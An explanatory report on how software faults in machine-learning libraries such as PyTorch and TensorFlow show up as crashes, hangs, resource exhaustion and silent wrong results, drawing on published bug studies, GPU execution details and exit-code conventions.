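# Symptoms of software faults in machine-learning libraries: crashes, hangs, resource exhaustion and silent wrong results

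## What a symptom is and how a machine-learning library runs a call

Machine-learning libraries provide ready-made routines for building and training models such as neural networks. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are the best known, and many programs also depend on two older Python libraries, NumPy for arrays of numbers and SciPy for scientific computing. A user writes a few lines of Python, and the library does the arithmetic in compiled code, often on a graphics processor (GPU). Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs*, counted about 1.8 million lines of source code in PyTorch and 3.1 million in TensorFlow. Users usually encounter the faults in this code as a program that stops, stalls, runs out of memory or finishes with a wrong answer, and they have to work backwards to find the cause.

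### Fault, state and symptom

A fault is a defect in the library's code. It can have no effect for years, until a particular input triggers it. The fault then makes part of the program's internal state wrong, and if the wrong state reaches the user, the user observes a symptom. This chain comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, who call its links fault, error and failure. Python programmers use "error" for a message on the screen, so "wrong state" is clearer for the middle link.

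A fault that Chen and colleagues found in MXNet, a deep-learning library from Apache, illustrates the chain. Programmers often use a negative position to count back from the end of an array. In a dimension of length 10, position −2 means position 8. The MXNet code subtracted the negative number instead of adding it, which gives 12. The line never ran as long as users passed positive positions, so the fault was dormant. When a user passed a negative position, the program stored 12 instead of 8. What happens next depends on the rest of the code. A bounds check would stop the program with a message. Without one, the program might read past the end of the array and crash, or continue with invalid data. If later code overwrote the 12 before using it, nobody would notice. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many wrong states never reach the user.

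Similar faults can produce different symptoms. Chen and colleagues describe two PyTorch bugs in which the code mishandled the shape of a tensor (an array of numbers with any number of dimensions). One made a cosine-similarity function crash. The other padded an image in the wrong dimensions, and the program continued with wrong values.

The chain also continues into the user's own program, which takes the library's bad output as input. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes a small model in Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, that scored 100% accuracy after training. When the user saved it and immediately reloaded it, it scored 50%, and no message appeared. The fault was in how Keras restored the model's weights, but a user may well suspect their own code first.

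That user could tell something was wrong only because they knew what the second score ought to be. An oracle is any procedure that decides whether an observed output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues separate oracles that need knowledge of the particular program from "implicit" ones that do not. A crash is the standard implicit case, because almost any program that crashes with a memory fault is faulty, whatever it was meant to compute. Recognising a wrong number requires knowing what the program should have computed. Barr and colleagues define an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, but say it is unattainable except in the most trivial cases.

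### The path of one call

The line `C = torch.mm(A, B)` multiplies two matrices in PyTorch. Matrix multiplication is an operator, a tensor operation that the library offers. A kernel is the routine that does the arithmetic on a particular device, and PyTorch has different kernels for the CPU and the GPU. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) follows a similar call and finds that it can pass through more than 20 C++ functions between the Python line and the kernel.

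The first of these checks that the arguments `A` and `B` are tensors and converts the Python objects into their C++ counterparts. If a user passes a string by mistake, the library raises a Python exception at this point. The exception is not a symptom of a fault, because the library is correctly rejecting an invalid argument.

Next comes the dispatcher, the part of PyTorch that picks the code to run. Orenstein (2026), in *How Does the Dispatcher Work?*, explains it as a lookup by keys. Each tensor carries a set of keys for the things that matter to it, such as the device that holds it. The current context can switch further keys on or off, so that the active set is

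(keys of the tensors ∪ keys switched on) − keys switched off.

The dispatcher runs the code for the highest-priority key first. For many calls that code is a layer, which does some work and then dispatches the call again, rather than a kernel. One such layer, autocast, changes the precision of the inputs. It typically converts the inputs of a matrix product to 16-bit numbers for speed and the inputs of a sum to 32-bit numbers for accuracy. Another layer, autograd, checks whether training will need gradients from this step and, if so, records what it needs to compute them later. Each layer switches its own key off before passing the call on. Otherwise, an operator that PyTorch breaks down into smaller operators could end up calling itself again and loop forever, which the user would see as a hang.

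The call finally reaches the operator's own code. According to *PyTorch internals* (ezyang, 2019), a talk for would-be contributors, this code must check that the dimensions fit (a 2×3 matrix can multiply a 3×4 one but not a 4×3 one), allocate memory for the result, select the version written for the data type, and compute. PyTorch then wraps the finished tensor in a Python object and returns it to the user as `C`. Details of the C++ have changed since 2019, but Red Hat's 2026 account gives the same order: parse, dispatch, record for gradients, compute.

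A fault at each point could lead to a different symptom. A missing dimension check can let a kernel read memory that does not belong to it. A mistake in allocation can waste memory, and a mistake in the arithmetic gives a wrong number. The other libraries in Chen and colleagues' sample have broadly the same layers, from user-facing functions down to hardware-specific code. Of the 845 bugs that they could assign to a layer, 260 were in the operator implementations, more than in any other layer, and only 59 were in the hardware and operating-system layer at the bottom.

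### Queued work on the GPU

On a GPU, the call usually returns before the multiplication is done. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* (2017) explains that the CPU adds the operation to a queue and goes on to the next line of Python while the GPU works through the queue. (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs.) The variable `C` may therefore refer to a result that does not exist yet. NVIDIA's *Asynchronous Execution* states that such a queue, called a stream, runs its operations in the order they were added.

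The user can mostly ignore this, because PyTorch waits for the GPU by default whenever the program copies data back to the CPU. Printing a value from the GPU forces a wait, and so does making a decision that depends on such a value. NVIDIA's *Writing Sync-Free Code* gives the example of checking whether a loss, the number that training tries to reduce, exceeds a threshold.

But the queue makes symptoms harder to interpret. An error on the GPU surfaces late, at a line that may be unrelated to it. Timing a single call may measure little more than the time taken to queue the work. A program that uses more than one stream also has to synchronize them itself. PyTorch's documentation shows a program that fills a 100×100 matrix with random numbers in one stream and sums it in another. The sum may start before the matrix has been filled, and then it adds up whatever is in memory at that point. That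 mistake is the user's, but a library that makes it internally has a fault with the same symptom, which may appear only under some timings.

### Eager and compiled execution

Everything so far describes eager execution, in which the library runs operators one at a time as Python reaches them. In compiled execution, the library first translates a whole stretch of the program into optimised code and then runs that code. PyTorch users request this with `torch.compile`. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. TorchDynamo analyses the Python bytecode and extracts the tensor operations into a graph, in which each node is an operation. TorchInductor then optimises the graph and generates low-level code from it, in C++ for CPUs or in a language called Triton for GPUs. Ordinary compilers turn that code into a form the machine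 can execute.

The optimising step can change the program a lot. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices, adds a constant and sets negative values to zero. Eager execution runs three kernels and writes two intermediate results to memory. A compiler may fuse some of this work into one kernel and never store those results separately. PyTorch can also rewrite operations that change a tensor in place. In Orenstein's example, `t.add_(5)` overwrites `t`, while the rewritten version creates a new tensor `t2` and then copies its values back into `t`. This is safe only if the library keeps track of every other variable that shares memory with `t`.

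The compiler also stores finished graphs for reuse, together with the conditions under which reuse is valid. If a condition is too loose, the program runs a stored graph where it is not valid. The user's source code is correct in such a case and may give the right answer in eager mode.

### Ranks

Large training jobs need more than one GPU. A distributed job runs as several cooperating processes, called ranks, each usually driving one GPU with its own queue. The ranks sometimes exchange data in a collective operation, a communication step that every rank in a group must join. A common example is summing gradients after each training step. If one rank never joins, the others wait for it.

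Even a single matrix product can become a distributed computation. Orenstein describes DTensor, a PyTorch feature that shows the user one large tensor but divides its data among ranks. To compute `C = A @ B` (`@` is Python's matrix multiplication operator), DTensor redistributes the pieces so that each rank can do a sensible local multiplication, then redistributes the results. With two ranks, one might hold the left half of `A` and the top half of `B`, and the other the remaining halves. Each rank's multiplication then gives a full-size matrix in which every entry is only part of the sum, so the ranks have to add their matrices together. If the library skipped that addition, each rank would hold a matrix of the right shape with the wrong numbers.

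### Rounding and the order of operations

Splitting a sum among ranks, or among the threads of one GPU, changes the order of the additions. This can change the result, unlike in exact arithmetic, because floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits.

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000 the numbers that it can represent lie 8 apart. Now add 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in two different orders:

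- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1.
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0.

In the second line, the bracket should give −99,999,999, but no 32-bit floating-point number has that value. The nearest ones are −100,000,000 and −99,999,992, so the computer rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears. Every step follows the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

The example is extreme, but each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms, and kernels differ in how they group them. PyTorch therefore does not guarantee bitwise identical results across releases or platforms, or between CPU and GPU even when the inputs are identical. The input's shape can also matter. In the forum thread *Why matrix multiplication returns inconsistent results with different sizes?*, a user who multiplied only some of a matrix's columns saw small discrepancies that vanished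 once the subset reached 13 columns. The reply was that PyTorch can pick different algorithms for different shapes. Another forum discussion, *Numerical differences between numpy and pytorch?*, attributes mismatches between the two libraries to slight differences in how they divide the work among several threads.

Settings can have a much larger effect than grouping. Recent NVIDIA GPUs offer a fast mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs of a 32-bit multiplication to fewer digits. In PyTorch's comparison on a pair of 10,240×10,240 matrices, with a 64-bit calculation as the reference, the largest error was 0.0031 in full 32-bit mode and 0.1747 in TF32, about 56 times as much. The entries had an average size of about 81. TF32 took 0.016 seconds instead of 0.11. PyTorch allowed TF32 for matrix products by default from version 1.7 to 1.11 but has not since 1.12, so an upgrade could change a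 program's output even if no one had introduced or fixed a fault.

Two correct kernels may therefore disagree, so exact equality is a poor oracle. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct behaviour and sound if it accepts nothing else. By these definitions, an oracle that requires identical digits is incomplete, and one that accepts anything that does not crash is badly unsound. In practice testers allow a small difference, called the tolerance, and can miss a fault that changes the result by less than that.

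### Four classes of symptom

The table sorts symptoms by what the user can observe, since the cause is usually unknown at that stage.

| Class | What the user sees | Is there a message? | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | The program stops before finishing | Usually a Python exception; a crash in compiled code may leave only a short system message or nothing | The stop itself |
| Hang | The program keeps running but makes no progress | Usually none, unless a time limit expires | A clock, and some idea of how long the step should take |
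| Resource exhaustion | The program uses up memory, disk space, file handles or another finite resource | Often "out of memory"; sometimes none, if the operating system ends the process | Readings of resource use over time |
| Silent wrong result | The program carries on or finishes normally with a wrong output or behaviour | None | An oracle for that particular computation |

Other authors define these symptoms differently. Chen and colleagues count a program that ends with an "out of memory" message as a crash. This report classes it as resource exhaustion, because the line that fails is often just the last one to request memory. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output, which is nearly the opposite of a silent wrong result.

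A program is slow rather than hanging if its step counter still advances, however slowly. Slowdowns belong with resource exhaustion because in both cases the library uses far more of some resource than the task requires. One TensorFlow bug in Chen and colleagues' collection could make handling certain images more than 50 times slower, though the output was still correct. The code started decompressing each image when a lighter call that calculates its dimensions would have been enough.

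A NaN ("not a number", the value that floating-point arithmetic gives for 0/0) counts as a silent wrong result if the correct answer was something else and no message appeared. If a check detects the NaN and stops the program, the user sees a crash. Sometimes NaN is the right answer, as for the logarithm of −1 in real arithmetic. The `logaddexp` operator that Red Hat traces computes log(eˣ + eʸ), and its kernel uses the difference between the two inputs. If both are infinite, that difference is NaN, although the correct result is infinity, and only a special case in the code prevents the operator from returning NaN.

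Wrong text is the hardest symptom to classify. If a program otherwise runs normally but shows false information in a progress bar or log line, the fault is silent. Tambon and colleagues also count incorrect information in the user interface as a silent fault. A program that stops and gives a misleading reason has still crashed. Chen and colleagues found 31 bugs caused by wrong exception messages and classified 18 as crashes and 13 as incorrect functionality.

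## How often each symptom is reported

Most figures on symptoms come from studies of public bug trackers. PyTorch, TensorFlow and many related libraries keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can open an "issue" to describe a problem or submit a "pull request" to propose a change. The library's developers review these changes and merge the ones they accept. Researchers take a sample of these issues and pull requests, read each one and note the symptom.

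### Which records the researchers read

Some studies sample bug fixes. Jia, Zhong and colleagues (2021) did the first such study, on TensorFlow, in *The Symptoms, Causes, and Repairs of bugs inside a Deep Learning Library*. They searched closed pull requests for words such as "bug", "fix" and "error", read the results and kept 202 bug fixes. Only 84 of these had a matching bug report, so a sample of fixes can include faults that nobody had reported. Chen and colleagues read 1,250 pull requests to obtain 250 bugs each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J, a Java library. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied libraries for large language models (LLMs) in *The Foundation Cracks*. They narrowed 6,204 code changes made in 2024 to 313 fixes, 230 in Transformers, Hugging Face's library of models, and 83 in vLLM, an engine for running trained models.

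A merged fix is good evidence that the fault was in the library, but its description may not mention what users saw. Chen and colleagues could not identify a symptom for 31 of their 1,000 bugs. Partly for this reason, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) started from issues instead. For *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, they took 308 closed issues, each linked to a merged pull request, from DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, three frameworks for training and running LLMs on many GPUs.

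*An Empirical Study on Bugs Inside PyTorch*, by Ho, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), repeats the TensorFlow study on PyTorch. It also uses issues with a linked fix, but the researchers sorted them by number of emoji reactions to find the bugs with the most impact, and worked down the list until they had 200. Of these, 194 were real bugs. The researchers warn that PyTorch's issues as a whole may have a different distribution.

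Other samples contain problems that users reported, whether or not anyone changed the library. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, took closed issues labelled "bug" from five engines, discarded user errors and kept 929 bugs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, collected 705 failures from the trackers of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models and traced only 101 of them to software defects. Most of the rest came from incompatible versions, wrong settings or too little hardware.

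*A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, December 2025) covers the same three frameworks as Yu, Niu and colleagues' study but selects issues in the opposite way. Its 849 issues exclude any that had a linked pull request or that the developers solved by changing the framework's own code. The sample therefore shows what users struggle with, and many of the issues are not faults in the library.

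### How people label a record

In most of these studies, two people use part of the sample to draw up a list of symptoms, often starting from an earlier study's list. They then label more records independently and compare their labels, and a third person settles disagreements.

Two people who guessed would still agree some of the time. Most of the studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

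κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of records on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each person labels 60% of the records as crashes and 40% as something else. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.79. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

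The final kappa values for agreement between labellers are high. Liu and colleagues report 0.927 for symptoms, Yu, Wang and colleagues more than 0.92, and Ma and colleagues an average of 0.84 across symptoms, causes and fixes. Jia and colleagues report only the percentage agreement, 92.57%, which is not corrected for chance. Ho and colleagues report no kappa because their labellers worked in pairs and discussed each bug until they agreed.

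Chen and colleagues' two labellers reached a kappa of only about 0.35 on the first 5% of their records, and Yu, Niu and colleagues' pair reached 0.5 in their first formal round. Discussion then raised both values above 0.9. Even labellers on the same team, using the same list of categories, needed to talk before they applied it in the same way. Separate teams have had no such discussion, so a high kappa in each of two studies does not mean that "crash" covers the same cases in both.

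Some records do not belong in the sample. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper about a tool that checks PyTorch models, re-examined 28 records listed as PyTorch bugs in a published dataset and found that six were questions rather than bugs.

### The counts

In the table, "wrong result or behaviour" combines classes such as functional error, incorrect functionality, unexpected output and feature failure. "Slow or wasteful" covers programs that take far more time or memory than they should.

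| Sample | Crash | Wrong result or behaviour | Hang | Slow or wasteful | Build failure | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues: 202 TensorFlow fixes | 54 (26.7%) | 72 (35.6%) | 3 (1.5%) | 3 (1.5%) | 48 (23.8%) | 22 (10.9%), mostly warnings |
| Chen and colleagues: 1,000 fixed bugs, four frameworks | 514 (51.4%) | 243 (24.3%) | 3 (0.3%) | 21 (2.1%) | 188 (18.8%) | 31 (3.1%), symptom unknown |
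| Ho and colleagues: 194 fixed PyTorch issues | 68 (35.1%) | 62 (32.0%) | 1 (0.5%) | 25 (12.9%) | 22 (11.3%) | 16 (8.2%), warnings |
| Jiang and colleagues: 230 Transformers fixes | 130 (56.5%) | 84 (36.5%) | 2 (0.9%) | 9 (3.9%) | Under "other" | 5 (2.2%) |
| Jiang and colleagues: 83 vLLM fixes | 39 (47.0%) | 36 (43.4%) | 1 (1.2%) | 6 (7.2%) | Under "other" | 1 (1.2%) |
| Liu and colleagues: 929 bugs, five LLM engines (some with two symptoms) | 603 (64.9%) | 241 (25.9%) | 35 (3.8%) | 53 (5.7%) | Under "crash" | None |
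| Yu, Wang and colleagues: 705 user-reported LLM failures | 431 (61.1%) | 239 (33.9%) | 19 (2.7%) | 16 (2.3%) | Under "crash" | None |
| Ma and colleagues: 423 issues from the training stage | Spread over several classes | Partly under "unexpected performance", 93 (22.0%) | 15 (3.5%) | Memory alone: 83 (19.6%) | Separate stage | Remaining classes |

Crashes are the largest class in every sample that has a single class for them, except the oldest. Hangs make up less than 4% of every sample. Yu, Niu and colleagues also found that crashes, incorrect functionality and build failures were the most common symptoms in distributed frameworks, and that hangs were the least common. Chen and colleagues compared how symptoms ranked by frequency in their four frameworks and found a correlation above 0.8 between every pair of frameworks.

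The proportions vary much more between studies than the order does. Jia and colleagues found 133 cases of wrong results or behaviour for every 100 crashes, Ho and colleagues found 91, and Jiang and colleagues found 71 across their two libraries. Yu, Wang and colleagues found 55, Chen and colleagues 47, and Liu and colleagues 40. None of these samples is very recent. Jiang and colleagues' fixes date from 2024, and Yu, Wang and colleagues stopped collecting data in April 2025.

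### Why the percentages do not line up

One reason is that the studies classify memory problems differently. Chen and colleagues count running out of memory as a crash, but using too much of it as poor performance. Jiang and colleagues describe a fault in Transformers that kept a copy of a GPU tensor for too long, raising memory use from less than 68.9 GB to more than 80 GB. They class it as poor performance. On a GPU with 80 GB, the program would probably have run out of memory, and the fault could then have counted as a crash. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by putting memory problems in their own class, which makes up nearly a fifth of their training-stage issues.

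Studies also classify installation failures differently. The three older studies label a library's failure to compile a "build failure". Liu and colleagues count it as a crash, and 132 of their 603 crashes happened while users were setting up the engine. Jiang and colleagues' sample has almost no build failures, probably because people install these libraries as ready-made packages. These classification choices can have a large effect on the totals. Yu, Wang and colleagues' 431 crashes include 79 memory failures and 34 build errors. Without those, crashes fall from 61.1% of the sample to 45.1%.

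Even the meaning of "silent" varies between papers. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), a paper on automated testing, classifies hangs and memory errors as "crash bugs" and slowdowns as "silent bugs". Ma and colleagues' "unexpected performance" category includes slow training, numerical instability, malformed tensors and incorrect logging, so it doesn't give a separate count of slowdowns or wrong results. Their hang category omits about eight hangs that occurred while processes were starting up, because they classify those as setup failures.

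"Incorrect functionality" also covers more than wrong numbers. In one of Jia and colleagues' functional errors, a TensorFlow function printed only the first three columns of a four-column tensor by default, so the tensor appeared to have the wrong shape although its values were correct. Of Chen and colleagues' 243 cases, 105 gave wrong predictions, 115 gave wrong intermediate states and 23 built the wrong model structure.

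Two of the studies cover TensorFlow using merged pull requests, but they report different shares for the same symptoms. Crashes make up 26.7% of Jia and colleagues' sample and 48.8% of Chen and colleagues' TensorFlow bugs, while wrong behaviour makes up 35.6% and 17.2% respectively. The first sample runs from December 2017 to March 2019 and the second from August 2020 to October 2021. TensorFlow may have changed in between, or the two teams may have classified symptoms differently, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

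A study's sampling rule can strongly affect how often each symptom appears, as two studies show. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) covers 123 reported bugs in TorchDynamo, the first stage of PyTorch's compiler, and 88 of them (72%) are crashes. *TensorBound* (2026) covers faults in which a compiler or runtime system connects a tensor to the wrong data or state. In its PyTorch sample, 65 of 71 reports (92%) have a wrong result or state as their main consequence, mostly because the researchers accepted PyTorch issues only if they were labelled as silent correctness problems. In its JAX sample, the figure was 41 of 77 (53%).

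Samples of user problems need particular care, because most of the crashes in them may have nothing to do with a fault in a library. Yu, Wang and colleagues trace 149 of their 431 crashes to dependency conflicts and only 35 to software defects. Crashes are the most common symptom in their full sample, but of the 101 failures caused by software defects, which are the most relevant to faults, 63 gave incorrect output and 35 crashed. These defects include mistakes in the models' own code and in the tokenizers that turn text into numbers, so the result may not carry over to a library like PyTorch.

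### Whether trackers understate silent faults

A fault usually gets into a tracker only after someone has triggered it, noticed that something was wrong and traced the problem to the library. A crash is obvious to the user, and its error message often helps with tracing because it may name the library function that failed. Silent faults are easier to miss and produce no error message, so trackers probably understate their share.

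If a fault that crashes is k times as likely to enter the sample as a silent one, the true ratio of silent faults to crashes is k times the recorded ratio. Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 cases of incorrect functionality and 169 crashes. If all 120 were silent, the two kinds would be equally common at k = 1.4, and silent faults would make up 59% of the combined total at k = 2. None of these studies measures k, so even if most recorded faults cause crashes, we can't conclude that most faults do.

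The kinds of wrong output that people report suggest that k is well above 1. Liu and colleagues looked at 102 bugs in which an LLM produced unexpected text. The text was garbled in 37 cases, meaningless in 20, the wrong length in 15 and repetitive in 13. A reader could probably notice these 85 cases without a reference answer. The other 17 involved inconsistent output, for example when an engine and the original model gave different text even with all randomness switched off. Someone had to compare two outputs to find those. A fault that made a model slightly less accurate but left its text fluent would be much harder to spot. Faults in these engines may tend to garble text rather than degrade it subtly, but people failing to notice the subtle faults seems at least as good an explanation.

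The researchers' own filters may add to the bias. Yu, Wang and colleagues searched for issues containing words such as "error", "crash", "hang" and "incorrect". Python's error messages usually contain one of these words, but a complaint about strange text might contain none.

Testing tools can look for faults that nobody has reported yet. *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* (2026) describes FlowMuT, a tool whose developers submitted 14 new reports for PyTorch and 41 for MindSpore, another deep-learning framework. A report counted as new only if the tracker had no similar issue. None of the PyTorch reports was about a crash. They included incorrect gradients, integer overflow and unexpected NaN or infinite values. One would expect this if PyTorch's users had already reported most of the crashes that the tool could trigger. But 31 of the 41 MindSpore reports were about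 crashes, so unreported faults are not always silent. The reports also exclude anything that rival tools in the experiment had found, so they are a poor estimate of all unreported faults. The frameworks' developers had confirmed 41 of the 55 reports and fixed the bugs in 7, so a study based on fixes would have missed most of them.

The counts also depend on when a study ends. Jiang and colleagues mention that several LLM libraries incorrectly implemented gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients over several small batches, and that this silently harmed training for years. A study of issue trackers that ended before anyone noticed would have counted none of these faults.

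However, someone who discovers that a library computes wrong numbers may be more likely to report it than someone whose program crashed and who quickly found a workaround. Developers may also take the report more seriously. Li and colleagues found that wrong output was the second most common symptom among high-priority `torch.compile` issues, and PyTorch has a label for silent correctness problems, which suggests that its developers give them special attention.

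Ho and colleagues sampled the PyTorch issues with the most reactions, which allows a rough test of whether users' interest raises the count of wrong results. Wrong behaviour accounts for 32.0% of their sample, against 31.6% of the PyTorch bugs in Chen and colleagues' sample, which was not selected by reactions. Crashes are less common, at 35.1% against 42.4%, so wrong behaviour is more common relative to crashes. The bigger difference is in slowdowns, which make up 12.9% of Ho and colleagues' sample but no more than 3.6% for any framework in the other study. Differences in labelling could explain some of this, but users' interest seems to raise the count of wrong results only modestly.

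Extra attention also cannot help with faults that nobody notices. If users noticed every crash but only one silent fault in four, a noticed silent fault would have to be four times as likely as a crash to be reported for the two kinds to be equally well represented in the tracker. That is impossible if more than a quarter of crashes are reported, because the required reporting rate would exceed 100%.

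## Exceptions, aborts and segmentation faults

A crash can produce a detailed description of what went wrong or only a word or two, depending mostly on which layer of the software stopped the program.

| What stopped the program | In a terminal | In a notebook | Usual exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python exception that no code handled | A traceback, the exception type and a message | The same text below the cell | 1 |
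| Abort | Often a line about a failed check, then "Aborted" | A notice that the kernel has died | 134 |
| Segmentation fault | "Segmentation fault" | A notice that the kernel has died | 139 |
| Illegal memory access or failed assertion on the GPU | A traceback with "CUDA error", perhaps at the wrong line | The same text, and later GPU cells fail too | 1, or 134 if the program then aborts while shutting down |

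### Python exceptions

A traceback lists the function calls that were in progress when the exception occurred, with file names and line numbers. In a notebook the Python process survives an exception, so the user can still inspect earlier variables.

Some exceptions come from faults in a library. An image model in Transformers could raise a `TypeError` for certain input sizes, such as 384×384 (Jiang et al.). In vLLM, a Mistral model could crash because the library relied on an attribute, `id_to_byte_piece`, that the tokenizer did not have.

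Most exceptions have causes other than faults in the libraries. *Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?* (Wang, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) collected 92,542 exceptions saved in 64,031 public notebooks and classified 746 of them by hand. The most common type (17.8%) was a reference to an undefined variable, typically because someone had run the cells out of order. About two thirds of the exceptions occurred in code that used machine-learning libraries. Of these, 25% came from calling a library function incorrectly, 20% from misunderstanding the data and 20% from notebook problems such as cells run out of order. Library faults can therefore explain at most about a third of the exceptions in code that used these libraries.

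The exception type only slightly narrows down the cause. In the same study, `ValueError` covered both arrays with incompatible shapes and a scoring function that received a mixture of yes/no labels and continuous numbers. The message after the type is usually more informative.

Wang and colleagues selected notebooks that had cells with a saved error output. This probably excludes most native crashes, because a process that dies in compiled code has no Python exception to save. The user instead sees a notice that the kernel appears to have died and will restart. In Jupyter, the most common notebook software, the "kernel" is the Python process that runs the cells, not a GPU kernel. The notebook page stays open because it belongs to a different program, but all the variables are lost.

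This notice looks the same after an abort, a segmentation fault or a forced stop by the operating system. If the compiled code printed a message, it may be in the terminal or log of the Jupyter server. Otherwise, the user can run the same code as a script and read the exit code.

### Signals and exit codes

When compiled code goes wrong, the process usually receives a signal, a numbered notification that ends it unless the program has installed a handler. Bash, a widely used command-line shell, converts this number into an exit code. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the Bash manual, gives the rule: a command that dies on signal N gets the code 128 + N. In Ubuntu's list of signals, an abort is number 6 and an invalid memory reference is number 11, which gives:

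- Abort: 128 + 6 = 134.
- Segmentation fault: 128 + 11 = 139.

By the same rule, code 132 means an illegal instruction (signal 4), which can happen when a package was compiled for a newer processor than the one running it. Code 136 means a "floating-point exception" (signal 8). Despite the name, the usual cause is dividing an integer by zero, since dividing a floating-point number by zero normally gives infinity or NaN. Code 137 means signal 9, which is often a sign that memory ran out.

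In Bash, `echo $?` prints the exit code of the last command. Python's `subprocess` module instead reports the signal as a negative number, so a job launcher written in Python may show −6 or −11 for the same crashes.

An abort is deliberate. According to GNU, the abort signal means that the program itself detected an error and called `abort`. Developers put checks in compiled code for conditions that should never occur, such as a negative array size, because stopping is safer than continuing in an invalid state. But an abort ends the whole Python process, and a `try`/`except` block in the user's code cannot catch it.

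Aborts can also happen without an explicit check in the library. An unhandled C++ exception causes one. The system's memory allocator may also abort if it detects that its records are corrupt or that a program has freed the same block twice. The code that caused the error may have finished running long before the abort.

A segmentation fault occurs when compiled code reads or writes outside the map of addresses its process may use. The processor checks every access against this map, and the operating system sends signal 11 if the check fails. The map is coarse, so a read that runs past the end of one array but lands in another array of the same process triggers no signal.

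### Why GPU errors surface late

An invalid access on the GPU doesn't send the process a signal. CUDA records an error code, and PyTorch raises a Python exception when it next learns of it. By then the CPU may have moved on by many lines, as in this program:

```python
rows = embedding(tokens)    # a bad index causes the error here
hidden = layer(rows)
loss = hidden.mean()
print(loss.item())          # the traceback may point here
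```

The first three lines only queue work for the GPU. The last line forces the CPU to wait for the GPU, and the error appears only then, so the traceback points to the `print` line instead of the operation that failed.

PyTorch 2.7.1's error message, reproduced in the forum thread *CUDA error: an illegal memory access was encountered problem*, warns that the traceback might be incorrect and suggests setting `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1`. Mao (2026) explains in *CUDA LAUNCH BLOCKING=1* that, with this setting, a call that starts a GPU kernel does not return until the kernel has finished. The CPU can no longer run ahead, so the traceback ends at `embedding(tokens)`.

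The user has to restart the program with the setting on, which can be slow. In another thread, *Practical tips for "RuntimeError: CUDA error: device-side assert triggered"*, a user complains that this could take several hours if the error first appears in, say, the 70th pass through the training data. If the program can recover the batch that failed, running that batch on the CPU may be quicker.

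Forced waiting also prevents kernels from overlapping, so an error that occurs only when two of them run at once may disappear. According to Mao, if the program gives correct results only with the setting on, missing synchronization is a likely explanation.

After most of these errors, the process can't use the GPU again. NVIDIA's *runtime_cuda_error_explanations.py*, which explains CUDA's error codes, covers the two common cases. Error 700, an illegal memory address, leaves the process in an inconsistent state, and all further CUDA work returns the same error. After error 710, a failed assertion on the GPU, all existing allocations are invalid. Both errors require terminating and restarting the process.

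Catching the exception in Python is therefore not enough to recover. The user in the thread about assertions tried a debugger, but after the error they could neither read existing GPU tensors nor create new ones, so they couldn't trace the bad index. A training program in this state also can't copy the model's weights off the GPU, so it loses all progress since its last checkpoint. In a notebook, the user has to restart the kernel.

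Some GPU errors are less severe. NVIDIA attaches no such warning to error 701, which means that a kernel could not start because it required more threads or other resources than were available.

### An out-of-range index in an embedding lookup

The same mistake can produce almost every symptom described so far. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a row of numbers in a table called an embedding. Suppose a small table has 10 rows, numbered 0 to 9, each holding four 32-bit numbers. Each row takes 16 bytes, so row i starts 16 × i bytes after the beginning of the table, and the whole table takes 160 bytes. The user then runs the model with the wrong tokenizer, which produces the index 11.

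The best outcome is a clear exception. For an out-of-bounds index, NumPy reports "index 11 is out of bounds for axis 0 with size 10", which gives the user both the invalid index and the axis size. PyTorch also raises an `IndexError` when the table is on the CPU.

Checking the indices in advance is harder if the table is on the GPU. The CPU can read a GPU tensor's shape immediately, but it would have to wait for queued GPU work to finish before inspecting the indices inside. PyTorch therefore checks them inside the kernel. GPU code can't raise a Python exception, so a bad index triggers an assertion instead. The user gets error 710, possibly reported at an unrelated line, and has to restart the process.

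Without a check, the kernel would calculate the address of row 11 and read bytes 176 to 191, past the end of the table. PyTorch rounds GPU allocations up to multiples of 512 bytes, so this table would have its own 512-byte block, with room for 32 rows. Row 11 would fall in the unused part of the block, and the kernel would return whatever four numbers were there. Row 32 would be at the start of the next block, which might belong to another tensor. An index of 10 billion would point 160 GB past the table, most likely at memory the process isn't allowed to access. That would cause an illegal memory access on a GPU or a segmentation fault on a CPU. An index far out of range is therefore more likely to cause a crash than one that is only slightly too large.

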